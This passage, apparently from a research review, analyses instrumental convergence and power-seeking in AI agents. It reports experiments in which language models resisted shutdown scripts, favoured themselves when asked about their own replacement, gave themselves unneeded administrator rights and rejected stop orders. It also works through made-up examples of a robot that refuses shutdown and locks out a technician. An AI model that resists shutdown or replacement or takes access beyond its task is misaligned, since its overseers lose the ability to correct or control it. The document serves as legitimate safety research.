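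Defenders of the theorems can answer that the count describes a default to use when we have no other information. Tarsney uses random goals this way, to represent ignorance of what an agent wants. He adds that if an agent's goals are hard to check before deployment, designers should not be extremely confident that they have trained a default tendency out of it. He thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

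This is a good argument for caution and for tests like ARC's. It is weaker as a forecast, because designers always know something about an agent they have trained, and the default matters less as they gather evidence about that agent.

Krakovna and Kramar count only goals that fit an agent's training, but they treat all of those goals as equally likely. Thorstad objects to this in his paper on shutdown, using the example of an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then finds an unattended albino snake, which it never encountered in training. On their assumption, he argues, the agent is at most 50% likely to leave the snake alone, and less likely still if there are other ways to misuse it. Current models do better because they learn general features of situations, such as what counts as theft, and apply them to new cases. They might likewise learn that they should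 honour shutdown requests.

How well they learn this is an empirical question. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal. Thorstad accepts that models make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and that training may include too few shutdown requests, but he thinks the well-known failures depend on very simple systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he offers an exchange with GPT-4o as evidence that language models are different. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do midway through a long task when nobody has pointed out the problem.

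Turner came to doubt a different part of this premise. He and his colleagues counted reward functions, which can lead readers to treat a reward function as a description of what a trained agent wants, and he later called that a misconception. In training, an algorithm uses rewards to adjust the agent's parameters, and so reinforces whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. The agent need not represent the reward or pursue it. A robot rewarded for reaching a storeroom may come to want to be there, or to follow the painted line that leads there, or it may learn a set of habits that hardly amount to a goal.

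The theorems are still true of optimal policies. But if Turner is right, we can't infer the share of trained agents that will keep their options open from the share of reward functions that favour doing so. We would need to know which goals training tends to produce. Gallow and Tarsney avoid the problem by discussing an agent's desires directly, but they don't say where the desires come from. Turner's objection is also a problem for designers, because a robot they reward for accepting shutdown may not come to want to accept it.

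### Does keeping options open mean power over people?

Turner and colleagues proved results about shutdown, but only conjectured that agents would gather resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad argues that the unproved claim is the one that matters most. Shutdown avoidance is a reply to the objection that we could always switch off a dangerous agent, but it does not show that the agent would be dangerous. A tendency to seek POWER does not show this either, since an agent that wants to benefit humanity or save the whales also has reason to seek it.

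One possible argument for filling the gap is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and people could use the same resources to close them. Gallow doubts that getting rid of people would help, because other deliberating agents keep forcing new decisions on us, and a future without them might contain fewer choices. An attack on people might also leave a great deal to chance, since it would depend on how they responded. The warehouse robot, for example, would lose a technician who could have repaired its wheels if it locked her out.

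Whether one agent's power reduces another's depends on what the agents want. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and refuse to defer, one friend can be sure of getting her choice only if the others cannot block it. Tarsney thinks power must then be at least partly rivalrous, though he leaves a formal treatment to later work.

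Shutdown is a clear case of rivalry because the robot can't be sure of running until it finishes its task if the technician can stop it at any moment. If the robot prevents the technician from stopping it, it has taken a little power from a person, even if it wants nothing else from anyone. Whether it would take more power depends on how many of its other options people could block and whether they would want to.

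### Would the agent take power at any cost?

Thorstad distinguishes what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. In his example, money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank, even if they could get away with it. Agents can have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one. He argues that we would need to show that many AI agents are likely to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity before concluding that they will do so. He calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and finds no good argument for it in the theorems.

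Even an agent with a single goal has to weigh the drawbacks of gaining power. Gallow notes that if an agent's only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just make that person wait longer.

Tarsney's framework lets us calculate how much risk of failure an agent would accept when seeking power. Suppose an agent values outcomes between 0 and 1, expects 0.5 if it leaves things as they are, and would expect 0.9 from a more powerful position. If a failed attempt is worth 0, trying is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 44%. If the agent instead expects 0.85 from leaving things as they are, the chance of failure must be below about 6%. An agent that expects to do well without more power therefore has much less reason to risk seeking it.

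Predictions are firmer when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so there is no need to compare different kinds of power, and easy and hard agents both want it. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world more like the present one, where even the most powerful have rivals and pursuing power rules out things like a quiet private life, he expects instrumental convergence to have relatively little predictive value. He also allows that an agent might be so averse to seeking power that it refuses to do so even when power would bring about the outcomes it prefers.

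### Measurements on language-model agents

Current language-model agents have no realistic chance of gaining absolute power, so this analysis makes only weak predictions about them. Researchers have measured whether these agents avoid shutdown or acquire access they do not need, but the results are hard to connect to the theorems.

Schlatter and colleagues ran what Thorstad regards as the most comprehensive experiment on shutdown resistance. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

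The researchers had told the models to finish the problems but not, at first, to allow the shutdown. When they added that instruction, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance also fell to 2% when they said that the instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Conflicting instructions seem to explain most of the original result, though Grok 4's behaviour under the milder instructions is harder to explain this way.

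Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistency instead of resistance. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace its current AI system with a candidate that had better test scores, by up to five percentage points on average. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. A small gain may not justify the trouble of switching, but a model's answer should be the same in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the candidate. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and it exceeded 40% for 13 of the 23 models.

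The models may simply have been arguing for whichever side they were on, so the researchers also asked them to judge as outsiders. The models' verdicts as outsiders generally matched their verdicts as the candidate, but in the most biased models they matched the verdicts given as the current system weakly or not at all. So most of the inconsistency came from reluctance to be replaced. This is evidence against the models simply arguing for their own side, but a model could still be imitating how it thinks a current system would behave.

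Reasoning reduced the bias. Qwen3-8B's rate was 85.6% when it answered directly and 41.6% when it reasoned first. If the model were protecting itself as a means to some further goal, one might expect more reasoning to strengthen the bias. But reasoning models may also be better at noticing a test. The rate for the reasoning version of a larger Qwen model fell from 33% to 20% when it was told it was being evaluated. A low rate can also reflect poor judgement. In a separate test under its own name, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any competitor at least half the time, including some with worse scores.

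In both experiments the models faced an explicit threat of shutdown or replacement. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested whether agents would take unneeded power in the course of ordinary work. Seven models administered a Linux computer, on tasks where extra access might help but was not necessary. For example, an agent asked to create a read-only account for an auditor might also give itself administrator rights that require no password. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of power-seeking, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from zero to 5.6% across the models.

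In some runs, the researchers warned the agents that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. The judge flagged 1% of tasks when this warning was the only change and 2% when nothing was changed. These are too few cases to show that the warning reduced power-seeking, but there is no sign that the warning increased it.

The highest rate, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, may reflect confusion more than power-seeking. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks, and it often started on the next one before anyone had given it instructions. On the other hand, the researchers had tuned the judge to ignore some routine uses of administrator rights, and no task lasted more than 25 turns. Agents that took 16 to 20 turns sought power in 8.7% of tasks, compared with 1% for those that finished in five or fewer, so longer tasks might produce higher rates. Developers have since released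 more capable models than any tested here.

The agents were much less reliable when ordered to stop. During some tasks, Azarm and colleagues sent a security alert telling the agent to abandon its work. The alert included a verification code that also appeared in the agent's original instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these alerts, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs. The researchers recorded these refusals separately from power-seeking. Claude's responses described the alert as an apparent trick because it came as a user message rather than a system message, while GPT-5.2's responses requested signed credentials. If those were the real reasons, an agent can resist a legitimate order to stop without having a goal of preserving its own options, and improving how it verifies the order might help more than changing its goal.

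## What happens when an agent is rewarded for its own options

None of the models in those experiments was rewarded for keeping its own options open. Since 2005, researchers have built simpler agents that are rewarded for this, mostly to explain how animals behave when they have no specific reward, or to help machines explore.

### Measuring an agent's own options

The simplest measure counts the states an agent can reach in a given number of steps. Players of the board game Othello use a similar idea called mobility, the number of moves open to a player, and usually try to increase it. But a plain count doesn't account for actions with uncertain results.

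Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that does. Let A be a sequence of actions and S′ what the agent's sensors show afterwards. The agent's empowerment in state s is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \right].$$

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the agent's actions, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know them. The difference measures how much of the outcome the agent controls. The maximum is over all the probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions. Engineers call this quantity channel capacity, because the same formula gives the most information a noisy telephone line can carry.

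If an agent can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, and can tell them apart, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all k are equally likely, so empowerment is log₂ k bits. One outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits. With two steps available, the warehouse robot has 2 bits at the fork, 1 bit in the workshop and 0 bits once it is off.

Noise lowers empowerment. If the robot chooses between two rooms but ends up in the wrong one a tenth of the time, its empowerment is about 0.53 bits instead of 1. Control that the agent cannot perceive doesn't count. In Klyubin and colleagues' example, a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but this adds nothing to the patient's empowerment if the patient never perceives the result.

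The original definition of empowerment fixes all the actions in advance, which can make a safe place look dangerous. *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016) compares this to driving through a city with every turn and stop decided beforehand, which would be dangerous even where a driver who reacts to traffic would be fine. In its test world, an agent that measures empowerment this way heads for a cramped corridor, while one that can react prefers the open centre. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version that allows for reactions. It gives the upper limit as T log₂ |𝒜| bits for T steps with |𝒜| actions available at each, so ten steps with four actions can give at most 20 bits.

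Another family of measures uses the entropy of whole paths into the future. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the value of a state under a policy π as

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left(\alpha H(A \mid s_t) + \beta H(S' \mid s_t, a_t)\right)\right].$$

Here A is a single action and S′ is the next state. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set how much each counts. An agent that picks evenly among nine moves earns about 3.2 bits a step from the first term. In a state with only one action and one result, it earns nothing from either term.

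*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) treats empowerment and path entropy as versions of the same idea, but the two differ when outcomes are random. In a room that moves its occupant at random, an agent has no empowerment over its next position, but a path-entropy agent with a positive β earns reward because it cannot predict where it will go.

### Behaviour that nobody rewarded

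In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) put an agent on an endless grid where, at each step, it can stay still or move to one of four neighbouring cells. It can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits wherever it starts. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits for an agent near it. A box that the agent can see and push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because each combination of agent and box positions counts as a separate outcome. The same formula therefore gives higher values away from obstacles and near objects that the agent can use.

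They suggested that a predator could be included simply by giving all the agent's actions the same effect once it is dead, so that its empowerment is zero.

A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), simulated a cart with a pole hinged on top. The agent could push the cart left or right, and at each step it chose the push that led to the state with the most empowerment over the next ten pushes. Its objective didn't include keeping the pole upright, but it balanced the pole. When the pole is upright, the agent can still make it end up at many different angles. If the pole leans too far, it falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment drops to zero.

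Wissner-Gross and Freer also reported tool use in *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013). They simulated objects under a force that pushes them towards states with more varied future paths. In one puzzle, a large disk knocked a small disk into a tube too narrow for the large one, freeing a third disk that was stuck inside. In another, two disks pulled both ends of a string at the same time and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that agents driven in this way could be seen as "competing to consume future histories".

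Their formula may not explain these results. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, pointed out that if the random noise in a system is the same everywhere, the path entropy is the same from every starting point. The force depends on differences in path entropy, so it should be zero. Walls don't change this if objects bounce off them without losing energy, as they did in the simulations. Kappen allowed that the objection might not apply to the tool and cooperation puzzles if parts of those systems were unobserved. He made no such exception for the simpler examples, which included a pole that swung itself upright.

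Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues avoid this problem because their agents are rewarded for the entropy of their own choices, and the choices available do depend on the state. They placed an agent in an arena of four rooms, each with a small food source. The agent used up energy at every step and died when it ran out. It was rewarded only for the variety of its actions, not for eating. It went straight to food when its energy was low and otherwise wandered through all four rooms. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one source. A third agent, which moved at random, died before it had seen much of the arena.

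In another world, a simulated mouse had to get past a cat to reach its food. The mouse often approached the cat and then ran around an obstacle, so that the cat followed and left the food unguarded. It ran clockwise and counterclockwise about equally often. A mouse that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive learned the same trick but ran clockwise 90% of the time.

These agents survived, gathered resources and drew a rival away from what they needed, all without a specific reward for doing so. This behaviour is unsurprising given the formulas. The researchers modelled death as a state with no further choices, so an agent rewarded for having choices had to avoid it. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the method to agents that cannot observe everything, gives the same explanation for their life-preserving behaviour. The worlds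 were tiny, and none included a person who might want to switch the agent off. The experiments are good evidence that option rewards produce survival and resource-gathering, but they do not show what such an agent would do to people.

Some researchers want an agent to preserve itself. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) recommends empowerment for that purpose, because an agent with more empowerment should, on average, be more likely to avoid death. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, treat the same tendency as a possible danger. They argue that agents can seek power both as a direct result of maximising empowerment and as a means to other goals. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few. If both regions give the same short-term reward, an agent that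 cares only about that reward may be indifferent, but one that also seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

The example works for any agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment. The paper also claims more broadly that AIXI, an ideally intelligent agent, maximises empowerment even though its objective includes only reward. The argument for this claim is weaker because it shows only that a term measuring the gap between a learning agent's policy and the best policy shrinks to zero. When the gap closes, the agent's estimate of its empowerment becomes exact, but the agent may still be in a state where its empowerment is low.

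### From a tendency to a rule

Turner and colleagues' theorems are about how many goals favour keeping options open, so designers might still choose a goal that does not. If they reward an agent for its own options, however, they have chosen a goal under which more options are better by definition, and it does not matter how common such goals are. When defining power-seeking, Turner and colleagues remark that an agent seeks more power by maximising its open options than by not maximising them.

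Adding an option reward to a task can never make an agent that plans optimally hold fewer options. To see why, let T(x) be the total task reward from a plan x, and O(x) the total options it keeps open over time, on whatever measure the designers use. The agent maximises T(x) + wO(x), where w is the weight on options. Suppose x is the best plan at weight w, and y is the best plan at some higher weight v. Then

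$$T(x) + wO(x) \ge T(y) + wO(y),$$
$$T(y) + vO(y) \ge T(x) + vO(x).$$

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the task rewards leaves (v − w)(O(y) − O(x)) ≥ 0. Since v is larger than w, y must keep at least as many options open as x. This result holds for every task, while the theorems hold only for most reward functions.

The following example uses made-up numbers to show how rewarding an agent for its own options can affect a well-chosen task. A technician asks a robot to shut down, and the designers have set the task reward so that complying earns the most. The robot could instead stay on, or stay on and take the technician's key.

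| Choice | Task reward | Options left | Total at w = 0.04 | Total at w = 0.1 | Total at w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay on | 0.9 | 2 bits | 0.98 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Stay on and take the key | 0.7 | 3 bits | 0.82 | 1 | 1.6 |

The robot's designers never rewarded it for disobeying or for owning keys, but it does both if w, the weight on options, is high enough. When w is zero, it lets itself be shut down. Staying on lowers its task reward by 0.1 but leaves it with 2 bits of options, so it refuses to shut down once w is above 0.05. Taking the key lowers its task reward by another 0.2 and adds one more bit, so it takes the key once w is above 0.2.

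In the table, the robot is rewarded for its options only once. Most designs reward them at every step, so a much smaller weight is enough to make the robot refuse to shut down. At a discount rate of 0.99, 2 bits per step add up to 200 bits if the robot keeps running. If the task reward still comes only once, the robot refuses to shut down when w exceeds 0.0005.

A robot rewarded for having options loses reward when it uses them, unlike the planner in the economists' example, who uses her options once she has the survey results. If the robot has a sheet of steel that it can cut into any one of eight parts, it loses 3 bits when it cuts the sheet, whichever part it makes. If cutting earns a reward of 1 and the bits are counted only once, the robot leaves the sheet whole whenever w, the reward per bit, is above 1/3.

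Klyubin and colleagues compare empowerment to money in a person's bank account, since more money means more options. For someone who doesn't know what to do, they recommend actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control". This is reasonable advice for a person who will later use these things for some other purpose, but an agent rewarded only for empowerment has no reason to use them except to gain more.

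People can also close off an agent's options, so the agent can gain by stopping them from doing so. If the robot earns 2 bits a step and runs undisturbed, its discounted total is 20 at a discount factor of 0.9. If there is a 10% chance at each step that a technician switches it off for good, the total is about 10.5. Locking the technician out therefore raises the robot's total by about 9.5 bits, even if its reward does not otherwise depend on her.

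A milder version of this has appeared in simulation. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it cannot predict, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids the other. This is harmless when it reduces collisions. But restraining the other agent would score just as well under the formula if it made that agent equally predictable and took no more effort.

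Klyubin and colleagues note that an agent can also raise its empowerment by changing its sensors and actuators. In their grid world, an agent that cannot see the pushable box has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere, while one that can see it has up to 7.79. By the same logic, a warehouse robot would gain empowerment by connecting itself to the building's cameras and doors, even if it didn't need them for its deliveries.

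A 2013 Inside Science article described Wissner-Gross and Freer's results as the reverse of the science-fiction story in which machines become intelligent and then try to take over. In their theory, intelligence comes from an impulse to seize control of the future. This offers little reassurance to designers, because a capable agent would have that impulse from the start.

### Why the pull is strongest at shutdown

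An agent rewarded for its own options therefore keeps more of the options its designers measure. How much power this gives it over people depends on how the designers measure options and on which options are easiest to get.

Heitzig and Potham criticise empowerment because it has no clear connection to anyone's ability to reach goals. The same fault can make it less dangerous as a reward. A robot that can set and see 20 light switches can produce more than a million patterns, which is 20 bits of empowerment. If those bits take less effort to get than a key, the robot might spend its time at the switchboard and leave the technician's property alone. Thorstad's Dreamland uses a similar idea. However, the robot still loses all 20 bits when someone turns it off, so the switches give it a new reason to resist shutdown.

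POWER is harder to inflate in this way, and it has a ceiling. Turner and colleagues prove that an agent's POWER in any state is at most the highest reward in the environment, averaged over the goals considered (Proposition 5.4). A state reaches this ceiling if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and can stay in any of them.

If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the ceiling for N states is N/(N + 1). It is 0.8 for four states and about 0.89 for eight, and it always stays below 1, so each additional state adds less than the one before. A measure in bits instead grows by one bit each time the number of outcomes doubles.

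Suppose the designers of the robot in the table reward POWER instead of bits, and the robot can settle in one outcome if it complies, four if it stays on and eight if it also has the key. If it can reach each outcome in one step, its POWER is 0.5, 0.8 and about 0.89, respectively. The robot now refuses to shut down when w is above 1/3, and takes the key when w is above 2.25. Comparing these thresholds directly with the old ones would mean little because the units differ, but the ratio between the two thresholds has grown. With bits, taking the key needed four times the weight that refusing shutdown did, and now it needs nearly seven times. The ceiling on POWER therefore does more to discourage the robot from gathering resources than from avoiding shutdown.

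Proposition 5.5 compares two states that can each reach the other in one step with certainty. If rewards lie between b and c, then

$$\left|\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) - \text{POWER}(s',\gamma)\right| \le (c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

For rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.1 at a discount rate of 0.9, and at most 0.01 at 0.99. It is this small because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one in one step, and a single step hardly matters to a patient agent.

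A patient robot rewarded for POWER would therefore gain little from reversible moves, such as standing in one aisle instead of another. It would lose little by letting a technician pause it, if it were certain to restart a step later. It could lose more from a longer pause or an uncertain restart. It would lose a great deal from permanent shutdown at any discount rate, because it could never restart. In the small example world, the gap between 1/2 for the terminal state and 2/3 for the right branch stays the same however patient the agent is.

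The pull is therefore concentrated on irreversible events, which include permanent shutdown as well as broken vases.

The proposition doesn't carry over to rewards that look only a few steps ahead. In a ten-by-ten maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, differing even between cells that an agent could reach from one another. An agent rewarded for this kind of empowerment therefore has an incentive to be in some cells rather than others at every step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues saw this in their arena, where an agent maximising five-step empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

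### Small weights, caps and short horizons

A designer might reply that the bonus only needs to be small. In the table, any weight below 0.05 leaves the robot willing to shut down. More generally, if there are finitely many policies and a single one is best for the task, that policy remains the best when the weight is small enough.

But this weight depends on the situation. If staying on reduced the robot's task reward by only 0.01 instead of 0.1, the threshold would fall from 0.05 to 0.005. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how bad a small error can be when an agent can hold on to a means forever. Its example has three states. An agent that tries to leave the first state succeeds only occasionally. When it does, it reaches the second state, which is a means to the goal and reduces its reward by 1. From there it can move to the third state,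 which is the goal, and then it returns to the first.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the first state on each step. If it keeps cycling through the states, it earns about 0.97 per step on average. Now suppose the designers mistakenly give the second state a reward of 1. Under the mistaken reward, staying there earns 1 per step and cycling earns about 0.99. So the agent stays, and in reality loses 1 per step. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion between a means and an end leads to this result if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

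The paper proves this only for this example, and it defines the confusion more narrowly than a bonus for options. But in the example, an agent can rarely return to the goal and can remain at the means for as long as it likes. Open options are a means of this kind. The paper also gives a version for shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, and it earns reward for steps towards shutting down, it may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

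Designers can avoid this by rewarding changes in options instead of the options themselves. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues on extra rewards that leave an agent's preferences among policies unchanged. If Φ(s) is the number of bits in state s, designers can add a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) each time the agent moves from s to s′. The agent gains reward when it opens options and loses it again when it closes them. In the discounted sum of these bonuses, all the terms cancel except the one for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The bonus may help the agent learn faster, and it gives the agent no reason to refuse shutdown. But it also gives the agent no reason to avoid an irreversible mistake that its task reward doesn't already penalise.

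A cap limits how many options the agent can be rewarded for. If the robot in the table gets no reward for options beyond 2 bits, the third bit gives it no reason to take the key. It still refuses to shut down at the same weight of 0.05, because shutdown takes it from 2 bits to 0.

The cap may not even keep the robot from taking the key. Suppose that without the key there is an even chance that the technician will switch the robot off anyway. The robot's options are then worth only 1 bit on average without the key, while taking it secures 2 bits. The robot takes the key when 0.7 + 2w exceeds 0.9 + w, so the threshold is again a weight of 0.2. It now takes the key to protect the options it already has rather than to gain more.

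A short horizon can make an agent less ambitious. Wissner-Gross and Freer found that nontrivial behaviour appeared only when the horizon was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole needed to swing through a half-circle. An agent that plans ten steps ahead will not spend a year gathering resources. But it can still anticipate a technician switching it off, and it will miss an irreversible mistake whose effects begin on the eleventh step.

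It also matters whether the short horizon is the one for planning or the one for measuring empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues' cart chose each push by looking one step ahead and measuring empowerment over the ten steps after that, so it considered only eleven steps in all. An agent that adds up its ten-step empowerment over its whole future is much more far-sighted, and could give up options today to have more of them for years.

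Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues describe a small change to their formula that stops it favouring states with more actions. They replace the entropy of the agent's actions with that entropy minus the highest value possible with the actions available, so the best possible score is zero whether the agent has nine actions or one. If the objective contains nothing else, a dead agent scores as well as a living one. But the agent then also has no reason to protect its options from a mistake.

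The same problem limits what a designer can achieve by adjusting the weight. Suppose a shortcut would gain the robot 0.1 in task reward but destroy 2 bits of options by ruining irreplaceable equipment. The bonus deters the shortcut only if w is above 0.05. The robot in the table starts refusing to shut down at that same weight, because both cases involve the same trade between task reward and options. To deter the shortcut without making the robot refuse shutdown, the designer has to count options lost in a shutdown differently from those lost in an accident.

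## Penalising lost options instead of rewarding open ones

A designer can treat shutdown differently from an accident by penalising the agent only for options that disappear because of what it does. The penalty should apply if a robot ruins equipment that would otherwise have survived, but not if a technician is about to switch the robot off, because it would then lose its options even if it did nothing. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers proposed three designs based on this idea. Each gives an agent an ordinary task and compares what it can still do with what it could do in a baseline state.

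In the general form, the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the agent's options differ from those it would have in s′, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Designers must choose the baseline and whether d counts only losses or any change. These two choices largely determine whether the penalty reduces power-seeking, has no effect on it or increases it.

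### Three measures of lost options

The simplest penalty applies when an agent makes its starting state unreachable. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that the agent then receives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. If its task is to make an omelette, it receives the full penalty when it breaks the first egg and then has no reason to be careful with anything else.

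Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at every state. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from s to x: 1 if it is already there, 0.9 if it needs one step at a discount rate of 0.9, 0.81 if it needs two, and 0 if it can never arrive. The penalty is

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big),$$

the average loss of reachability over all states, with no credit for gains.

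For the warehouse robot, the baseline is waiting at the fork. Going right puts the fork and the off state out of reach, for losses of 1 and 0.9. It also brings the other two states closer, but only losses count, so the penalty is 1.9/4, or 0.475. Going left puts the fork, the workshop and the storeroom out of reach, for a penalty of about 0.68.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure options by goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a list of auxiliary reward functions, which may have nothing to do with the task. The agent receives

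$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on, and ∅ means doing nothing. The numerator adds up the changes, and the denominator rescales them so that the units don't matter. Suppose the agent could earn 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and pushing a crate into a corner would cut one of these to 4. The penalty would be 6/20 of λ.

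Two years after relative reachability, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from the reason side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. They add a reward for being able to do it:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i(s).$$

F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal state i. V_i(s) is how easily the agent can reach i from state s, the same quantity as R(s; x) above. D(s) is 1 if the current task is over and 1 − γ otherwise.

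So far, the design rewards open options, so it rewards an agent for gaining power as well as for keeping it. The final version therefore credits the agent for a future task only to the extent that it could also have done that task from the baseline state. In a deterministic environment, this means replacing V_i(s) with the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(s′). The agent still loses reward if it falls short of the baseline but gets nothing extra for exceeding it, which gives it the same incentives as relative reachability.

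### What the agent compares itself with

The obvious baseline is the agent's starting state, which works if nothing else in the world changes. In a gridworld built by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the dish. Agents given a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty, measured against the starting state, took the sushi off the belt, although this had nothing to do with their task. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference.

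The future-task reward has the same fault if it lacks a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe a world with two states, which moves from the first to the second by itself and can't return. An agent that keeps the world in the first state can still reach both, so it gains by interfering unless the designers think tasks in the second state are at least 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.99, tasks in the second state must be at least 100 times as likely.

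The same problem applies to shutdown, because switching an agent off is also an irreversible action by another person. An agent penalised for every departure from its starting state, whoever caused it, has the same reason to stop a technician from switching it off as to stop the customer from eating the sushi.

Designers can avoid interference by comparing the agent's state with the state that would have resulted if it had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for its loss. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this works for the future-task design whenever the world is deterministic. The agent's credit for any task can't exceed what the baseline earns, and doing nothing earns exactly that much, so an agent without a task of its own can't do better than doing nothing.

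This is harder when events are random. If a visitor knocks over a vase one time in ten, the agent should let that happen and still avoid breaking the vase the other nine times. To do this, it would have to know whether the visitor was going to knock the vase over, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how it could know that outside a simulator.

The inaction baseline also creates a new problem, called offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase continues to differ from the baseline. Several of the penalised agents rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

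Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step alone. The agent is penalised once for rescuing the vase, and from then on doing nothing leaves it intact. But looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. An agent that drops a vase from a tall building has done no damage yet, and by the time the vase lands, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers therefore project what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, assuming the agent stays idle afterwards in both cases, and compare the results.

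Even with the projections, an agent may have no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing means leaving the door open, so closing it doesn't reduce the penalty. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the vase stays whole in the baseline, so the agent has a reason to go back and shut the door.

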